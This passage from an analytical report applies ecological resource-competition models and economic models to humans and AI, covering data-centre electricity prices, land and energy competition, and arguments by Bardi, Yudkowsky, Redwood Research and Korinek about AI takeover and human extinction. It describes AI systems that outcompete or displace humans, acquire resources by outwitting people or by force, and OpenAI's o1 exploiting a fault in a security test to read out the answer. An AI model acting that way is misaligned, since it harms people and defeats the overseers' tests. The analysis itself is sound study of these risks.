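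### Electricity prices near data centres

The clearest measured effects on people are in electricity prices. The most closely studied case is PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 American states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes Virginia's data centres. The trade publication Utility Dive (2026) reported that wholesale power there rose 46% in price, from $79.57 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2025 to $116.53 in the same months of 2026. Average demand grew by only 2.2%.

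Part of the increase came from capacity payments. Besides buying electricity, PJM's customers pay power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. PJM sets these payments by auction and uses a forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy. Capacity costs rose from $6.39 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $19.61 in the first half of 2026, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* (2026). That rise accounts for about a third of the increase in the total over the same period.

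Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's markets, estimated that existing and forecast data centres accounted for $10.48 of the $116.53, or 9%. Even if none of that $10.48 had been in the price a year earlier, it would explain only 28% of the increase. But the estimate covers only capacity. It leaves out any effect of data centres on the price of electricity itself or on the cost of power lines, so their true contribution is probably larger.

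The monitor put the cost of data centres at $29.4 billion over PJM's last four capacity auctions. PJM's grid serves about 67 million people and each auction covers one year, so this comes to about $110 per person per year, including what businesses pay.

Most of this cost is for data centres that do not exist yet. Capacity in the December 2025 auction cost $16.4 billion. Utility Dive reports that the monitor attributed $6.5 billion of that to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for ones that had not been built. A data centre can raise the price of electricity before construction starts, whereas an alga can lower the phosphate in a lake only after it arrives.

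The same finding has appeared in several forms, which makes the dispute look wider than it is. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that speculative forecasts raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centres raised them by 4%. The 61% is the same $6.2 billion, expressed as a percentage of the $10.2 billion that capacity would otherwise have cost. The association also states in its headline that unbuilt data centres cost customers $47 billion over three years. That appears to be a mistake, because $47.2 billion was the total cost of capacity in three auctions, and the monitor attributed 45% of it to the forecasts.

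The disagreement is about who or what is to blame. PJM responded that prices accurately reflected supply and demand, according to Energy Connects' *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid*. Spencer and Singh also blame other causes, including long delays in connecting new power plants and a rule change that gave some gas plants less credit for being available. They say the forecasts may count some data centres more than once, because developers apply in several places before choosing a site. If so, customers have been paying for capacity to serve some data centres that will never be built.

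Power lines are a separate cost. Lapp (2026), speaking for Maryland's consumer advocate, told PJM's annual meeting that $22 billion of recent transmission projects were overwhelmingly for data centres. Maryland's customers are to pay $2 billion of that, although the state has few data centres. His office has filed a complaint about this charge, so it is a party to the dispute, but it is not controversial that neighbours may pay for lines they don't need.

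Data centres do not always raise electricity prices, however. Spencer and Singh compared American states between 2019 and 2024 and found that states where demand grew most generally did not have larger price increases. This is because building plants and lines accounts for about 40% to 60% of a power system's cost. Suppose a utility sells a million megawatt-hours a year at $100 each, and half the revenue pays for plants and lines. If a data centre adds 10% to sales and the grid has capacity to spare, the fixed cost is spread over more units and the price falls to about $95.50. If the utility has to spend 20% more on plants and lines to serve the data centre, the price rises to about $104.50. In the first case AI makes electricity cheaper for people, which an ecologist would call facilitation.

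In March 2026, Spencer and Singh found that prices for future delivery of electricity in Texas, another centre of construction, were roughly flat through 2030. Traders apparently expected new solar, wind and batteries to keep up with demand, though that forecast could be wrong. The comparison of states stops in 2024, before most of the increase at PJM, and state averages can hide higher prices near a cluster of data centres. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that data centres raise prices where they arrive faster than new supply does, and that PJM's customers have already paid a good deal for this.

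### Memory chips

Memory is the only resource of which AI uses a large share worldwide. CSIS expects data centres to use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. In 2025, OpenAI alone reportedly made agreements for up to 900,000 wafers a month of DRAM, the standard working memory, or about 40% of world output.

Memory chips are small and easy to ship, so a shortage reaches every country at once. In June 2026, American trade associations for carmakers, medical device manufacturers, retailers, telecommunications companies and others complained to the US government that demand from AI data centres was tightening supplies and raising their costs. The complaint is easy to believe because the chip factories are sold out, though the associations had an interest in making it.

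This is competition for one of AI's two limiting resources rather than for an upstream input. It would be serious for people if they needed memory chips to survive, but mostly they don't. Medical devices are the most obvious exception. Someone who pays more for a car or a phone is worse off, but their break-even levels of food and water, in Tilman's terms, have not changed.

### Whether food and water limit human numbers

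For people, food and water fit Tilman's definition of a resource only near starvation or severe thirst. When people have more than that, population growth depends little on either. Women in South Korea, where food is plentiful, have fewer than one child each on average, while women in Niger and Chad, where many people go hungry, have about six. Plentiful food does not itself lower birth rates, but countries that have it also tend to have higher incomes, more schooling for girls and better access to contraception.

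The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that scarce goods limited human survival and reproduction until roughly 1798, when Thomas Malthus published his essay describing this limit. Afterwards, production grew faster than the population's needs, at least in richer countries. People also chose to have fewer children, so not all of the gains went into supporting a larger population.

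Shortage also affects people differently from algae. In Tilman's equations, scarcity slows reproduction but the loss rate stays fixed. A famine reduces births but also kills people, so the human loss rate m rises steeply once food or water falls below what a body needs. One can still draw an L-shaped isocline for humans, with its corner at the least food and water that a population can live on. If either resource falls below that minimum, deaths exceed births.

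Outside the L, though, the human population won't necessarily grow. If women have one child each on average, each generation is about half the size of the one before, however much food and water there is. No point on the diagram would then give zero net growth. The human isocline therefore describes bare survival much better than current population change. For the same reason, a fall in human numbers later this century while AI capacity grows would not by itself be evidence of competitive exclusion.

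Local water shortages also limit human numbers less than one might expect. FAO's *AQUASTAT water data snapshot 2025* (2025) lists Kuwait and Qatar among the countries with the least renewable water per person, yet both are densely populated and neither is poor. They desalinate seawater and import most of their food. Desalination takes a lot of energy, so a country that relies on it has replaced a shortage of water with a need for energy, which AI systems also need.

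Food and water still matter. FAO expects the world's population to grow to 9.7 billion in 2050, when farms will have to produce about 50% more food than in 2012. About 1.2 billion people live in farming areas with severe water constraints. Human demand for the shared inputs will therefore rise for decades, even where birth rates are low, partly because people use more of almost everything as they get richer.

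Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that competition with AI could reduce human numbers without anyone starving. In their scenario, autonomous AI systems multiply and bid up the prices of land and energy. They call human fertility "increasingly a matter of choice rather than nutrition", and expect that people who could not afford enough space or education for children would have fewer of them. The limiting resource would then be something like housing, which requires land, and numbers would start to fall long before food ran short. They describe this part of their paper as speculative and offer no data on how birth rates respond to such prices. Birth rates in rich countries had been falling for decades before data centres used any noticeable amount of land or power, so AI's effect would be hard to separate from existing causes.

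## Redrawing the diagram for humans and AI

Whether humans and AI systems can coexist on Tilman's diagram depends on which resources are on its axes. If the axes are food and electricity and these come from separate sources, the two populations hardly affect each other. If both come from the same land, the result depends on how people divide the land. If the axes are land and energy, the result depends on how much land and energy each population needs and uses. All three versions use illustrative numbers and assume that water and chips are plentiful. One "human" or "AI system" could stand for any number of them. As in the earlier examples, resources renew at the same rate as consumers die or wear out.

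### Food against electricity

In the redrawn diagram, food is on the horizontal axis and electricity is on the vertical one. Suppose the human population holds steady at 20 units of food, the AI population holds steady at 10 units of electricity, and neither needs the other's resource. The human isocline is then a vertical line at 20, because extra electricity doesn't increase the human population. The AI isocline is a horizontal line at 10, and the two lines cross at (20, 10).

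The human consumption vector points straight left and the AI vector points straight down, so the wedge between them is a right angle. Every supply point above and to the right of the crossing supports both populations. The diagram has no region where one population displaces the other, so a population can be missing only where it could not have lived alone.

If each individual uses one unit of its resource, a supply point of (50, 50) supports 30 humans and 40 AI systems. Raising the electricity supply to 1,000 increases the number of AI systems to 990 and leaves the number of humans at 30. This is the case of zero niche overlap, which is what people have in mind when they say that humans and machines "eat different things."

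### Food and electricity from the same land

Suppose both resources come from the same 100 units of land. Each unit adds one to the supply level of food if it is a field, or one to the supply level of electricity if it holds solar panels. The supply point then lies on the straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), and moves up and to the left as fields become solar farms.

| Land for food | Land for electricity | Humans | AI systems |
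|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 30 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 70 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 80 |

Both populations persist with between 20 and 90 units of farmland, but their numbers always add up to 70, so each extra AI system means one fewer human. Below 20 units, the land cannot supply the food humans need, and they die out. Only the supply has changed from the first version, and the isoclines and consumption vectors are the same.

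If the division of land never changed, one could still plot the supply point and read off the result. The method fails when the division responds to shortages, because that breaks Tilman's assumption of independent supplies. Suppose landowners turn fields into solar farms whenever fewer than 12 units of electricity are left over, since scarce electricity sells well. With L for the land under panels, E for the level of electricity and F for the level of food,

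dL/dt = k(12 − E)

supply of food = a(100 − L − F)

Here k is the speed at which landowners respond. A low level of electricity increases L, and a higher L reduces the supply of food, so the two supplies are linked.

In the ordinary diagram, 30 humans and 40 AI systems coexist indefinitely at (50, 50). With the link, that balance does not last. When 10 units of electricity are left over, the AI population is steady but landowners keep converting fields. If the level rises to 12, they stop, but the AI population grows and draws the level back down, so they start converting again. The system reaches equilibrium only when panels cover all the land, and humans die out before then.

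Food shortages would presumably move land too. Suppose farmers take land back at a rate of k′(22 − F). Humans hold food at 20 just as AI systems hold electricity at 10, so both shortages are permanent and equally large. Land then gradually shifts to the population whose shortage moves it faster. Which population that is depends on who owns the land and what they can earn from it, not on growth, losses, consumption or natural supply.

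Higher farm yields help only for a time. If a field produced twice as much food, humans would need 10 units of land instead of 20, but the supply point would still eventually move past 10. Growing crops under the panels would help more, because the same land would produce both food and electricity.

### Land against energy

The third version puts the shared inputs themselves on the axes, with land on the horizontal axis and energy on the vertical. Both populations need land and energy. Humans use mostly land, for crops, and some energy for fertilizer and pumps. AI systems use mostly energy and some land for buildings and power plants. Humans and AI systems can therefore take the places of consumers A and B from the earlier example.

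| | AI systems (A) | Humans (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Land needed to break even | 1 | 4 |
| Energy needed to break even | 4 | 1 |
| Land used per new individual | 1 | 3 |
| Energy used per new individual | 3 | 1 |

The level of land here means the amount still free, and humans stop increasing when only 4 units remain. The supplies of land and energy are also closer to independent than in the second version, provided most energy comes from sources that take little land, such as gas or uranium. Solar power would link them again.

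The results for A and B also apply to humans and AI systems. At the supply point (12, 12), two humans and two AI systems persist. At (6, 14), humans die out because AI systems, though limited by energy, take up too much of the land.

A greater supply of energy is bad for humans in this version, even though they need energy too. With the land supply fixed at 12, the results are:

| Energy supply | AI systems | Humans |
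|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 28 | 8 | 0 |

Each additional AI system that the energy supports also occupies a unit of land. Humans already have all the energy they can use, so they gain nothing from the extra energy and lose land to the added AI systems.

### When AI needs less

AI hardware delivers roughly 40% more performance per watt each year, so a fixed set of AI requirements could soon be out of date. In Tilman's terms, greater efficiency might lower AI systems' R*, so that they could maintain their numbers with less unused energy available, or it might change their consumption vector, because each system would use less energy.

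Start with R*. At the supply point (12, 12), with everything else unchanged, a falling energy requirement has these effects:

| AI's energy requirement | AI systems | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 1.1 | 3.09 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 0 |

The human population shrinks by less than a fifth as the AI energy requirement falls from 4 to 1.1, but it dies out once the AI requirement drops below the human requirement of 1. AI systems then hold energy at 0.9, which is too little for humans, even though 8.3 units of land are free and humans need only 4.

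The same thing happens at every other supply point where humans could have lived, even those with more land and energy, because AI now has the lower R* for both resources.

The size of the human population would therefore provide little warning. The decline would be slow at first, because deaths only slightly exceed births when humans are just below their break-even level. Falling below that level would mean that energy had become too scarce to run farm pumps and make fertilizer, while AI systems still had enough to maintain themselves. This is a remote prospect because farming uses so little of the world's energy today, but the example shows why a large human population now is poor evidence of safety.

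The second kind of efficiency can reduce the human population, even though each AI system leaves more energy for others. Suppose each AI system uses 1.5 units of energy instead of 3, with the original requirements unchanged. At (12, 12), the AI population more than doubles, from 2 to 4.57, and the human population falls from 2 to 1.14. If each system uses only 1 unit, there are eight AI systems and no humans. This happens because the saved energy supports more AI systems, and each takes as much land as before. Humans are unaffected only if land use per AI system falls in the same proportion as energy use. Energy-saving chips would meet that condition if most of AI's land were under the solar panels that power them.

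Technology could also make land and energy interchangeable. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, suggests that very advanced technology would reduce all resource constraints to one, energy, because enough energy can, for example, recover minerals that have scattered into the environment. The diagram would then have only one axis, and the population with the lower energy requirement would displace the other. AI would not necessarily displace humans in this scenario. Human bodies consist of common materials that nature recycles, while machines use scarce ones that take a lot of energy to recover, so humans could still do some work using less energy.

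None of the three versions allows for one population needing the other's help, which is the basis for coexistence in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026).

### Bardi: AI will leave for space

In *The Limits to AIs*, the Italian chemist Ugo Bardi begins with the second version. AI systems need electricity from solar panels and people need crops, so the two compete for land, and he warns that humans "risk being paneled out". But he calls this competition "a transient situation". A solar panel in space, at Earth's distance from the Sun, receives 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, while the best sites on Earth average about 200. Bardi expects AI systems to move to where the energy is and leave most of Earth to humans, which would bring the two close to the first version. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece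 in Scientific American, had expressed a similar hope because machines need neither oxygen nor organic food, but it suggested that humans might have to persuade them to go.

Bardi compares the boundary to a treeline. Trees shade out grass in the valley, but grass survives high on the mountain, where it is too cold for trees. He estimates that 30% to 40% of Earth's ice-free land, such as tropical forests and cloudy coasts, is similarly poor for solar power but suitable for people. The best sites for panels are deserts, where few people live. This is the kind of trade-off that lets two species coexist when each does better in a different patch.

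The comparison has a weakness. Trees stop at the treeline because they cannot live above it, not because the valley is better. Solar panels still work under clouds, and Bardi concedes that AI could cover these regions too. His argument therefore also relies on AI having limited means and concentrating them in space.

If panels are scarce, he is probably right. By his figures, each one receives about seven times as much energy in space, so few would stay on the ground once launching them was cheap. If factories can keep making more panels, good sites become the scarce resource, and a poor site on Earth is worth using as long as it returns more than it costs. Consumers in Tilman's model behave in this second way, drawing a resource down to their break-even level regardless of how much they have found elsewhere. Solar developers today also build outside deserts, and many American solar farms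 stand on former cropland.

In the third version, energy from space does not help humans if the AI systems that use it still need land on Earth, because more energy then means more AI systems and less land. The next table shows how far the energy supply can rise before humans die out, with the land supply at 12.

| Land used per AI system | Energy supply at which humans die out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28 |
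| 0.5 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 244 |
| 0 | No limit |

So Bardi's conclusion depends on how completely AI leaves the land, and finding better energy does not guarantee that. A data centre in orbit that gets its hardware from Earth still uses some land and a lot of factory output. Bardi himself does not expect AI to leave completely. It would still need minerals, some of which may be easiest to get on Earth, and might keep solar farms near the equator to power the mines. It would also mine whatever humans have left. He expects humans to end up short of minerals, with simpler technology and a smaller population. Both populations persist in that future, but it resembles the third version more than the first because humans still lose out on a shared resource.

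### How long the transition could take

Competition for land could do lasting harm even if it is temporary. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) find that moving data centers into space depends mostly on launch costs.

| Cost of reaching orbit, per kilogram | How solar power in space compares |
|---|---|
| about $1,500 (present) | More expensive than power on Earth |
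| about $250 | Matches off-grid power on Earth |
| about $50 | Cheaper than any current source on Earth |

They expect orbital data centres to become competitive within three to five years if SpaceX's Starship rocket stays on schedule, but they think a meaningful share of computing is unlikely to move to orbit before 2030. They think cooling, which critics often call a fatal problem, is manageable. Broken chips are a greater handicap because nobody can replace them in orbit, so operators may have to launch about 38% more supporting equipment, such as solar panels and cooling systems. Slow links between satellites would probably limit the first orbital data centres to running trained models rather than training new ones. The forecasters assume that AI will not transform the economy in the meantime, which is a large assumption in this context.

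The US Federal Communications Commission gave SpaceX permission in November 2026 for a million data-centre satellites, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX has to launch only one by 2033, a tenth by 2035 and the rest by 2040, so we can't infer much from the approval about how soon computing will move into orbit.

Solar farms that could power all the world's data centres would cover an area equal to about 0.1% of cropland in 2030. If that area doubled every five years, roughly the pace projected for 2025 to 2030, it would equal a tenth of cropland in about 2063, which would give AI decades to move before land became scarce. If it doubled every year, as the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers did, it would reach a tenth by 2037, before SpaceX's final deadline. Bardi's prediction is therefore much more likely to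 hold if AI grows at the pace energy agencies expect than if it grows explosively, and explosive growth is what would put humans at risk.

### Yudkowsky: the size of the Solar System protects nobody

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues against the hope that superintelligent AI would spare Earth because there is so much else to use. In MIRI's *The Sun is big*, an essay from 2024, he calculates that Earth intercepts only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. To spare that much, an AI civilisation would give up the same share of its income as $77 is of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French businessman. But Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, because being rich does not make him want to.

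This is the second version on a larger scale, with the Sun's output replacing the 100 units of land. An advanced civilisation might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and light that the collectors absorb does not reach Earth's fields. The line along which the supply point slides is now immensely long, and humans need only a tiny stretch at its end. If AI can always use a little more energy, the supply point still reaches that end, just as the landowners in the earlier example converted every field.

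Yudkowsky also argues that gains from trade would not guarantee that humans could buy their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, a country that makes its own hot dogs and buns in 26 hours needs only 25 if it trades with a less productive neighbour, whose time falls from 50 hours to 45. But this calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist. What people produce with their share of sunlight may not be worth more to an AI than the sunlight itself, just as horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay.

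The argument also needs at least one powerful AI that always wants more resources. MIRI's essay defends this mainly by pointing to commercial pressure. If a company built an AI that was content with a small solar panel in the woods, it would regard the product as a failure and build a more ambitious one. Yudkowsky's example of ambition is OpenAI's o1 model, which had to break into a computer in a 2024 security test. The computer failed to start because of a fault in the test, so o1 found another fault, used it to start the computer and read out the answer. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence in pursuing a set task, but weak evidence that an AI would want unlimited energy for its own purposes.

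*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds a reply to arguments like Bardi's. AI would start out on Earth, so it would reach Earth's matter and oceans first, and waiting until it had built an industry elsewhere would slow it down. The AI could leave a gap in its solar collectors that followed Earth around the Sun, but this would be awkward because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. The collectors' waste heat could also overheat the planet unless the AI aimed it carefully.

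Yudkowsky is right that the argument he set out to refute fails. In all three versions of the diagram, a consumer that always benefits from more of a resource leaves its competitor only what the consumer cannot use, so abundant resources elsewhere do not protect the competitor. MIRI's essay claims only this. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky defends the separate claim that superintelligent AI would not care about humans.

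His figure of 800 gigawatts to keep humanity alive, at 100 watts per person, can mislead because it counts only the energy in food. Crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them. At an average of 150 watts per square metre, the world's cropland receives about 3,000 times that much power in sunlight, and people also need a planet warm enough to live on. The power needed to spare humans is therefore closer to all of Earth's sunlight than to 800 gigawatts, unless the AI feeds people in some other way. That is still less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

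### Whether a slight preference would be enough

Sparing humans would take so few resources that an AI with even a very weak wish to keep them alive might do it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with Yudkowsky that if AIs took all power and had no reason to keep humans alive, their industrial expansion would kill everyone. But it estimates that sparing humans would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control.

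The diagram cannot settle whether humans and AI would coexist, because it leaves out what a consumer wants. Tilman's algae never leave phosphate in the water for another species' benefit. One could add a preference by setting a level below which AI chooses not to draw down land or energy. In the third version, even an AI with a requirement of 0.9 would coexist with humans if it stopped at 1.1, and it would give up little by stopping there.

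Redwood Research puts the chance of such a slight motivation at perhaps 85%, and the chance that it would exist and be enough at around 70%. It estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if AI takes over, of which industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points. The rest comes from AIs killing people to gain or keep power, or because the AIs want them dead, which ecologists would class as interference rather than competition for resources. The figures are guesses, and Redwood describes the post as low-effort notes on a speculative topic. A reader who accepted the basic reasoning put the chance of AI caring even a little at no more than 10% to 15%.

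An AI's slight preference for sparing humans would be least reliable if many AIs were competing. Redwood Research acknowledges that if the AIs could not coordinate, sparing humans might take a large share of any single AI's own resources rather than a billionth of everyone's. Scientific American describes two future states run by AI. One looks after its people, while the other spends more on resources and technology, grows stronger, and may take over the first. In the diagram, an AI that stops at 1.1 units of energy coexists with humans only until another AI arrives that stops at 0.9.

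## Ownership, prices and control of supply

Tilman's diagram leaves out markets, laws and force. An alga takes phosphate from whatever water reaches it, but people and AI companies have to buy most of their resources, laws limit what anyone may own or build, and force sometimes overrides both. Economists have modelled how markets and ownership affect competition between humans and machines. In their models, the same technology can support more people or eliminate them, depending largely on who owns the land.

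### Humans and machines in one economy

"Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," the economist Anton Korinek told the Darden School of Business, but he gives both the same role in the economy. Each uses up resources to maintain itself, and each supplies labour. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, a set of conference slides, works through an example with a single good that both feeds humans and maintains machines. Output of this good, Y, is

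Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

T is a factor in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ measure how productive each is. In a competitive market, the owners of T receive a share α of output. Each human needs sₕ units of the good to survive and each machine needs sₘ, so a population grows if its members get more than they need and shrinks if they get less.

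Unlike Tilman's consumers, these populations also produce what they consume. An extra machine uses sₘ units but adds to output, and if it adds more than it uses, it leaves more for humans, which is a form of facilitation. But because the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before.

Korinek finds that the economy can support the most humans with no machines at all if

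(1 − α)Aₘ/sₘ < Aₕ/sₕ

In a world with as many humans as it can feed, each human produces sₕ on average, but one more would add only (1 − α)sₕ because there would be no extra land to work on. A machine would add Aₘ/Aₕ times as much as that extra human. If this is less than the machine's upkeep, sₘ, keeping the machine leaves less for people. The condition is a rearrangement of this inequality, (Aₘ/Aₕ)(1 − α)sₕ < sₘ.

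Suppose α is 0.3, the amount of land is 1, and Aₕ, sₕ and sₘ are also 1. The condition becomes 0.7Aₘ < 1, so a machine with the same upkeep as a human must produce at least 43% more before humans gain from having it. The table shows the largest human population possible at three levels of machine productivity, if humans own the land and machines get only their upkeep. (One unit of population could be a billion individuals.)

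| Machine productivity, Aₘ | Humans | Machines | Human wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4.42 | 6.63 | 0.25 |

Better machines lower the human wage, yet the land supports more people. At a productivity of 2, wages cover half of what each person needs, and rent from the land covers the rest.

If machines own the land instead, humans have only their wages. At the same productivity of 2, there are 5 machines, and a human could earn only 0.35, about a third of what they need to survive. Humans die out, even though the land and the technology have not changed.

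Korinek also considers a more general economy with many goods, in which machines keep improving. Both the value of an extra human worker and the number of humans then tend to zero, unless AI has no property rights, has no use for the fixed resources that go into human goods, or needs something that only human labour can provide.

The slides give no proof, and the result seems to assume that machines acquire more and more of the land. In the one-good example, humans die out because they lose the land, not because they share the economy with more productive machines. If they always kept half of the land, their population would be 0.92 at a machine productivity of 2, slightly below the population of 1 possible without machines. At a productivity of 10, it would be about 24, because better machines make their land more valuable.

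### Three ways for humans to survive

Under current law, humans and the organisations they run own the machines. Some lawmakers want to keep it that way. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, legislators in twelve American states have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious or include related provisions. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would both deny AI legal personhood and declare it non-conscious. Legal personhood matters here because it lets a corporation own property and sign contracts.

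Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that granting personhood to leading AI systems would be disastrous. According to the forum post, the bans are premature, although personhood could let AI systems legally accumulate resources and power.

A ban on ownership by AI may not be enough, because a company with human shareholders could buy land on the advice of an AI system that nobody overrules. Korinek suggests that large technology companies already resemble the machines he describes, since they absorb growing amounts of resources and their shareholders have little control. Korinek (2018) adds in a later set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, that machines could also get resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force, and gives the computer virus as an example.

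Humans also survive if AI has no use for the fixed resources that go into human goods. This is the earlier case in which food and electricity come from separate sources, which is not true today.

Humans are also safe from extinction in the model while AI depends on their labour. Tilman's diagram leaves out this mutual dependence. It exists today because people mine metals, build power plants and run chip factories, but it would end if machines could do all of this work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that machines cannot yet do. Nobody knows whether there always will be. Even if AI always needed some human labour, it might not need eight billion people.

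### How humans could lose their land

Humans could lose their land without anyone stealing it if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy. In this scenario, Korinek and Stiglitz expect humanity as a whole to benefit at first, because AI would mostly want materials such as silicon that people hardly use directly. Competition for land would come later.

Farmland can already be used for solar power, which could be more lucrative than crops. At an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour, a hectare of solar panels that yields 600 megawatt-hours a year brings in $18,000. A hectare of wheat that yields 3.5 tonnes brings in about $800 at $230 a tonne. The gap in profit is much smaller than the gap in revenue, because much of the solar revenue pays for the panels, and a solar farm also needs a grid connection and a buyer. Still, the example shows how people who need electricity could outbid people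 who need bread for the use of a field.

Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why humans might sell their land. Humans may be less patient than AI systems, and AI systems may earn more from the land and so offer more for it than other humans would. Each sale could be a good deal for the seller, but the seller's descendants would have no land.

They therefore suggest prohibiting humans from selling some of their holdings to AI, which would create a human "reservation". In the earlier example with 100 units of land, keeping 30 units as unsellable farmland would preserve 10 humans, no matter how much landowners could earn from solar panels. Owning a fixed amount of energy would not work, because people would use it up. They would need a permanent right to a yearly supply.

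The alternative is to pay people an income that rises with the price of land and energy. It has to rise because a fixed payment of $1,000 a month that just covers a person's food and energy would cover only half of them if prices doubled. An income leaves people free to choose where to live and what to buy, but they depend on the payer to keep paying it. Land that people can farm themselves is safer in that respect.

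### Machines that make more machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) show how humans could lose out even if they own everything. Their model economy runs on hardware and a fixed supply of electricity. Humans own the electricity and the companies, and decide how much electricity each machine gets. The software in each machine determines how much of the machine's output becomes goods for people and how much becomes new machines, which carry copies of the same software.

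Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and a machine that gets e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. Each unit of output can become either a machine or a consumer good, and machines wear out after one period. People get the most consumer goods when there are 100 machines. These produce 200 units, of which 100 replace the machines and 100 go to people.

Then a software copying error gives one machine a slight bias, so that it and its descendants each make 1.1 machines instead of 1. If companies cannot tell the two kinds apart, they give them equal amounts of electricity. The biased kind grows by 10% per period. After 48 periods it is almost as common as the original, and people get about 59 units instead of 100. Eventually there are 300 machines, each getting a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough for it to replace itself, and people get nothing. The machines have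 multiplied until the electricity for each fell to the break-even level, as algae do with phosphate.

A market can prevent this if buyers know exactly what each machine's software does. Machines that make too many copies then sell for very little, so companies lose money by running them and give them less electricity.

Ely and Szentes find that even slightly imperfect knowledge destroys this protection. Buyers in this version see an imprecise signal of how many machines each machine has made, so a weak bias is much harder to detect than a strong one. As the bias gets weaker, its advantage in making copies shrinks, but the market penalty for it shrinks much faster. A weak enough bias therefore always spreads. However accurate the signal, the only stable outcome is for machines to make only machines.

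In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, under which competitive markets allocate resources efficiently if certain conditions hold.

The model shows convincingly that the pursuit of profit alone may not keep machines working for people, but it is much weaker as a forecast. In the model, people cannot rewrite the software, and they keep selling their electricity to the machines as consumer goods disappear. Real governments would probably intervene long before consumption reached zero, if they still could. Ely and Szentes describe the human ability to unplug machines as apparently a best case.

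### Comparative advantage and its limits

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues more optimistically that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at every task, because AI cannot do everything at once. Each side has a comparative advantage, meaning something it can do while giving up less other work than the other side would.

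In Smith's example, an hour of medical appointments is worth $1,000 if an AI does it and $200 if a human doctor does. The same computing power could produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using the computing power for medicine would produce $1,000 less, so it makes sense to employ the human doctor.

This works only while computing power is scarce. Suppose it became so plentiful that the same amount was worth only $50 in its best other use. A fifth of it could then replace the human doctor for $10, and the doctor could not charge more than that. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) concludes more generally that once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages converge on the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

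Smith replies that computing power will keep its value however plentiful it becomes, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for it. The evidence is mixed. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell said Moore's law means that the value of computation halves every 18 months. But Patel pointed out that rents for H100 chips were rising, which he attributed to better models making computing more valuable.

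Computing power is limited for now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use leading models, or billions if they use efficient open models. By comparison, the world has more than three billion workers.

Smith's argument also requires AI to be limited by something that does not limit humans, such as computing power rather than energy or land. He concedes that if companies could always turn more energy into more computing power, it might make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. Motor vehicles displaced horses in this way, mainly because the city land and human effort that horses needed became more valuable in other uses.

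Smith doubts that energy will be the only constraint on computing, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But when he republished the essay in 2026, he added that it amounted to an argument for limiting data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need. His optimism therefore depends partly on the government setting the supply point.

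Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, objects that comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but not a wage that buys enough food. His argument uses a production function with labour L, capital K, land W and a technology level A:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

The exponents add up to 1. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies both labour and capital by a thousand while land stays fixed, output rises only about 500-fold and wages halve. If technology also becomes twice as productive, wages return to their original level.

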